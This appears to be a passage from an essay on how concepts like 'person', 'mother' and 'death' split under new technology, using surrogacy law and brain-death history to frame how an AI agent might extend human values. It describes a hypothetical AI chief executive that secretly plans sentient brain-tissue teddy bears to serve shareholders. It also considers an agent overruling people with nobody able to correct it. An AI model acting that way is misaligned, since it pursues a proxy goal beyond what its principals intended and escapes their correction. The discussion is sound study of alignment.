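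### How far the argument goes

The argument has a sound basis, because doubts about diamond arose when one of four features (origin, constituents, structure or substrate) varied without the rest. If each feature is either present or absent, four features allow 2⁴ − 2 = 14 mixtures, excluding the cases with all four or none. Ten features allow 1,022. "Person" could easily have ten, including a human body, memory, language, feelings and a single continuous life, so there are many more ways for new technology to separate them.

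But most of those mixtures will never exist, and many that do are easy to classify. A man who loses his memory lacks one of the usual features of a person but is obviously still one. Complicated concepts can also be more settled than simple ones, because people have argued about them for longer. Courts have been deciding what counts as theft for centuries, while almost nobody has spent much time on what to call hexagonal diamond.

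The carbon cases also don't suggest that doubt is common. They were chosen because they are hard, yet only hexagonal diamond still looks unresolved once speakers say which sense of the word they mean. Doubt is rare about death too. About sixty million people die every year, and almost none of those deaths are in doubt. Diamond shows only that a definition can look exact and work well for decades, yet still fail to settle a new case.

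Some doubts about values are also mild. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of US adults classified as having the condition from about 32% to 46%, with no change in their arteries. The word "healthy" is vague in an ordinary way, and a doctor can discuss a patient's reading and treatment without settling whether it applies to the patient.

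### Chimpanzees and carbon-14

Arbital compares people thinking about chimpanzees to a maximizer that has just learned about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14's extra ones matter. People are used to valuing whole human minds, much as the maximizer valued whole carbon atoms. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can see that a chimpanzee has some of them. It has empathy and can reason about means and ends, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and lacks recursive language, the ability to nest phrases inside other phrases.

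Suppose someone redefines "person" in terms of mental parts, so that an agent can apply it to brains. The new definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author was thinking only of humans.

| Definition of "person" | Typical adult | Newborn baby | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any living human being | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons about means and ends, and has empathy | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
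| The same, with recursive language | Yes | Not yet | No |

An author who made language a requirement to exclude chimpanzees would still have excluded babies, perhaps without noticing. Judges have faced the same problem. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Eugene Fahey, a judge on the state's highest court, pointed out in 2018 that babies can't bear them either, yet nobody thinks a court should turn away a case brought on a baby's behalf.

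Arbital calls the two problems "exactly analogous", which is too strong. Carbon-14 was a new discovery, whereas people knew about apes long before they knew about brain regions, and most had already decided that apes were not persons. Learning about the parts of minds gave them a reason to reconsider. Carbon-14 also has the one property that explains nearly all of carbon's chemistry, but no single property explains as much about persons. The comparison still holds on the most important point. Even if people know all the facts about chimpanzee brains, as Arbital assumes, they still have to decide how much to care about an animal with that mixture of abilities.

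### "Mother" after egg donation and surrogacy

Medicine has already separated the features of "mother", a concept people care about a great deal, since one woman can now supply the egg and another carry the child.

In 1990 Anna Johnson, a nurse in California, gave birth to a boy conceived from Crispina Calvert's egg and Mark Calvert's sperm. The couple had agreed to pay her $10,000. They fell out with her before the birth, and both women claimed to be the mother. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California had to choose between them.

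The court applied a 1975 family law, although the legislators who passed it were concerned with children born outside marriage and had hardly heard of surrogacy. Under that law, a woman could prove she was a child's mother by showing that she had given birth, and the court held that a genetic test was also proof. Both women therefore had acceptable proof, but California allowed each child only one natural mother.

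The majority ruled that when one woman gives birth to a child and another is the genetic mother, the natural mother is the one who meant to bring about the birth and raise the child. The boy would not have existed if the Calverts had not acted on their plan, and Johnson would not have had the chance to carry him if she had said beforehand that she meant to be his mother. The court also reasoned that if birth decided the matter and the couple changed their minds, a surrogate could find herself responsible for a child she had never agreed to raise.

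The court voted six to one (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Joyce Kennard, the only woman on the court, dissented. She thought the child's best interests should come first and that the birth mother's role "should not be devalued".

The UK Parliament based motherhood on birth instead. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the mother is the woman who carries the child, "and no other woman". The Progress Educational Trust's *Parenthood and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* notes that this applies whether or not the egg was hers. The table compares the two rules in three situations.

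| Situation | Supplied the egg | Carried the child | Meant to raise it | Mother, California 1993 | Mother, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg donation | Donor | Patient | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Surrogacy, couple's own embryo | Wife | Surrogate | Wife | Wife | Surrogate |
| Surrogacy, donated embryo | Donor | Surrogate | Wife | Unclear | Surrogate |

The last situation was unclear in California because the wife had neither of the two kinds of proof. In 1997 a Californian judge ruled that one such child, whose intended parents had separated, had no legal parents. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year by extending the test of intention.

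The British rule applies wherever in the world the surrogate received the embryo. If a Californian surrogate carries a British couple's child, the child can have one legal mother in California and another in Britain. Parliament provided a remedy without changing the definition. Adoption or a court's parental order can transfer parenthood after the birth, according to the official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*.

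The matter is still contested in the United States, which has no federal law on surrogacy (ABC News, *What to know about surrogacy dispute*, 2026). In August 2026 a surrogate from Alaska gave birth in Texas to a Californian couple's son, who had a severe heart defect. She sought custody so that she could make his medical decisions, saying she did not trust the couple to act in his interest. A Texas judge ruled against her, and she asked the US Supreme Court to intervene (Langford, *Surrogate isn’t the parent of the child she carried, Texas rules*, 2026). The Texas Supreme Court later cleared the way for the couple to take him to Los Angeles (Langford, *Texas Supreme Court rules baby delivered by surrogate can leave Texas*, 2026). Everyone in the dispute knew which woman had given birth and which was the genetic mother, but they disagreed about who should have authority over a sick child.

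### "Death" after the ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the heart, lungs and brain always failed within minutes of one another, so nobody had to say which failure was death. Ventilators then made it possible to keep oxygen moving through a body whose brain was beyond recovery. The encyclopedia article *Redefining Death* explains that the question became urgent after the first human heart transplant in 1967, because patients in this state were now possible donors. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls people asking whether the donors had already died or whether removing their hearts had killed them.

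Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, persuaded its dean to set up a committee made up mostly of doctors. That August the committee published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, 1968). It wanted irreversible coma to be "a new criterion for death". A patient who met the criterion would not respond to anything, would not move or breathe unaided, and would have no reflexes. Doctors had to rule out drugs and extreme cold as causes, and get the same results a day later. A recording that showed no electrical activity in the brain would support the diagnosis.

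The committee said it wanted a definition because patients who had permanently lost their minds were a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and because outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant. These are good reasons to want a decision, but they are not evidence that the patients are dead. Truog thinks the committee could reliably tell who would never wake up, but he finds it less intuitive that such a person has died.

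A presidential commission offered a better argument in 1981. It reasoned that the brain makes the body's organs work together as one organism, so when the whole brain has failed, a machine only maintains the appearance of life. The commission backed a model law under which a person is dead after irreversibly losing either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Most American states adopted that law or a similar one.

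That argument depends on a biological claim that the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged in 1998. He collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, including one in which it survived for more than fourteen years. The law and medical practice also differ, because some patients who meet the standard criteria for brain death have a part of the brain that still regulates hormones. A committee revising the model law paused its work in 2023 because its members could not agree.

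De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* reports that brain death is widely accepted around the world, but that many of the controversies remain unsettled. New Jersey lets people refuse the diagnosis on religious grounds, so a girl whom California doctors had declared dead in 2013 was legally alive after her family moved her there.

The most recent dispute is about the older test, loss of circulation. When a patient's life support ends and the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes and declare death. In one method of retrieving organs, surgeons then block the arteries to the brain and restart circulation in the rest of the body to keep the organs healthy. Critics ask how the loss of circulation can have been irreversible if surgeons can reverse it. Defenders reply that it was permanent, because nobody was going to revive the patient and no blood returns to the brain. Before resuscitation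 existed, any permanent loss of circulation was also irreversible, so lawmakers had no need to distinguish the two.

In *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (November 2026), Stein reported on new guidelines meant to protect donors in this kind of procedure, and on bioethicists' remaining doubts. In *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* (2026), Smith rejects the change, citing the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead and nobody may kill a patient to obtain them. Blocking the arteries breaks that rule only if the patient is still alive when the surgeons do it. Smith's objection therefore depends on which test of death is correct, which the two sides dispute.

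### Toys grown from brain tissue

Surrogacy and ventilators each separated features that had always occurred together. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, co-founders of Aligned AI, devised a scenario with less precedent.

A company trains an AI to be its chief executive, using examples of good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI doesn't cheat by hacking the stock ticker. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which act as companions and personal assistants. It gives the prototypes to shareholders at the annual meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is hostile, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears. The bears are supportive listeners and excellent at running their owners' social media accounts, and the owners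 gain prestige.

Armstrong asks readers to watch their own thoughts as they judge the plan. His own reaction is "I need to think about this more, and I need more information". He is uncomfortable about the tissue, but he notes that the bears are not human and that people already keep pets, some less sentient than the bears. He would want to know whether the bears can suffer and what, if anything, they prefer. He could approve or disapprove, depending on the answers.

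Two concepts splinter in this story. "Value to shareholders" separates from the share price, which is unexpected but not morally puzzling, because someone can try to compare what the bears are worth with what the shares lost. Whether it was right to create the bears is a harder question. Some of what Armstrong wants to know is factual, such as that the mirrored dog can't digest its food. But someone who knew everything the bears felt might still be unsure whether it was acceptable to make a creature that serves its owner.

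Armstrong thinks people usually extend their values to new cases in "non-stupid" ways, even though their conclusions may depend on which analogy comes to mind first. A reader may accept the bears if pets come to mind, but not if slaves do. He is right that hardly anyone would decide hacking the stock ticker was the moral thing to do. But that is a low standard, and Armstrong concedes that people are more likely than AIs to extend their values into something "actively evil".

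The scenario also can't show how often such puzzles will arise, because Armstrong built it to be ambiguous. He invites any reader with a firm opinion to adjust the details until they feel less sure.

### Where values differ from diamond

Someone who wants diamond can stipulate whether hexagonal diamond counts. The choice may cost somebody money, as the FTC's change of definition did, but it makes no difference to the crystal. Whether a brain-dead patient counts as dead, however, determines whether surgeons may remove the heart. How to refine "death" is therefore a moral choice, and it should not be made for convenience alone.

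Those with the most at stake often can't take part in the decision. The boy in *Johnson v. Calvert* had his own lawyer, who argued that Crispina Calvert was the mother. Adults can record in advance whether they want to donate their organs, but a chimpanzee can't instruct anyone, and the bears didn't exist when the AI planned them. An agent that defers to its programmers would be asking people who might profit from the answer.

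People also disagree more deeply about values than about what counts as diamond. In the slides *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong observes that moral outlooks based on honour, religion, law or total happiness share many conclusions but rely on incompatible concepts. Two people can therefore agree about nearly every ordinary case and still disagree about a new one, just as two refinements of "diamond" do. The builders of a maximizer can pick one refinement for their own machine, but a society that picks one definition of death applies it to people who reject it, unless it makes exceptions as New Jersey does.

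Jewellers and engineers manage with two senses of "diamond", and a similar separation sometimes helps with values. British law keeps its definition of "mother" and transfers parenthood by a separate procedure. Truog has proposed something comparable for organ donation. When a donor is permanently unconscious, doctors could ask whether the donor consented and whether taking the organs would do any harm, rather than whether the donor is dead. People would then not have to stretch the word "death" to cover what they want to permit. But the proposal would mean giving up the dead donor rule, which is why many people trust surgeons, so it could be as controversial as changing the definition of death.

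### Discovering an answer or making one

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct way to extend a moral concept to new cases. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On that view, there is a right answer about which beings matter, and people can get it wrong, as slave owners did. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept through a suitable process of reasoning, so extending a concept is partly a decision.

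The disagreement resembles the one over carbon-14 between the causal theory of reference and open texture. In the 1980s the realist philosopher Richard Boyd applied the causal theory to morality, arguing that "good" refers to whatever properties govern people's use of the word over time, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied by imagining a moral Twin Earth, where different properties govern the use of "good". On Boyd's theory, its inhabitants would refer to something else by "good", as they do by "water", and so could not really disagree with us. Yet if they called an act good and we called it wicked, we would seem to disagree. This is a strong objection to Boyd's theory, but it doesn't apply to realists who don't rely on a causal theory.

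The history of "mother" can support either reading. The California court discussed an old legal maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is, and quoted a law professor who found it ambiguous. The maxim could mean that giving birth makes a woman the mother, or only that it is conclusive evidence of a genetic tie. If birth was only evidence, the old concept already favoured Crispina Calvert, and a court could have discovered this without asking what anyone intended. Schloeder thinks earlier use of "mother" provides no right answer, but allows that there may be other reasons to regard some choices as right or wrong. A realist can accept both points, because "person" could be open-textured even if it is a fact that tormenting chimpanzees is wrong.

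Realism gives some support to extrapolation, because it holds that there is an answer for a capable agent to find and that the people it consults may be mistaken. The agent would treat their opinions as evidence. It might then overrule them and be wrong itself, with nobody able to correct it.

Constructivism gives an agent a reason to defer to people, because what they accept after proper reflection helps to make an answer correct. It doesn't settle who should take part in the reflection. Some constructivists also appeal to what people *would* agree to under ideal conditions, which an agent would have to extrapolate. Someone undecided between realism and constructivism has a reason to keep to clear cases, though this postpones the question, and the delay can do harm.

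### Why leaving a being out can wrong it

A piece of hexagonal diamond isn't harmed when an agent declines to count it as diamond. But if an agent protects only those who are clearly persons, it is free to use a creature with feelings that falls outside that boundary as material, and the creature may lose everything.

Caution favors a narrow definition of what an agent is told to make, such as diamond, but a broad definition of what it is told not to harm, such as persons, so that it spares anything that might be one. A broad definition can also hurt people. If doctors treat every donor whose death is in doubt as alive, some patients waiting for organs will die. An agent that gave weight to every possible person would also face the same problem as with simulated diamond. If it assigned each copy of a simple program a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person, a billion copies would count for as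 much as 100,000 people.

The conservative policy works best before the doubtful being exists, when an agent can still prevent any suffering by declining to make the bears. Armstrong doubts that a very powerful agent could avoid such questions for long, because even a sensible plan has strange side effects. For example, a company might hire someone who spends the salary on making bears, and the agent would have to decide whether preventing this was worth it.

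Once the being exists, leaving it out of a policy has consequences. In September 1992 the governor of California vetoed a bill to regulate surrogacy, saying that surrogacy's "full moral and psychological dimensions" were not yet clear and that comprehensive rules were premature. The boy Anna Johnson had carried as a surrogate had just turned two, and the state's highest court still had to decide who his mother was.
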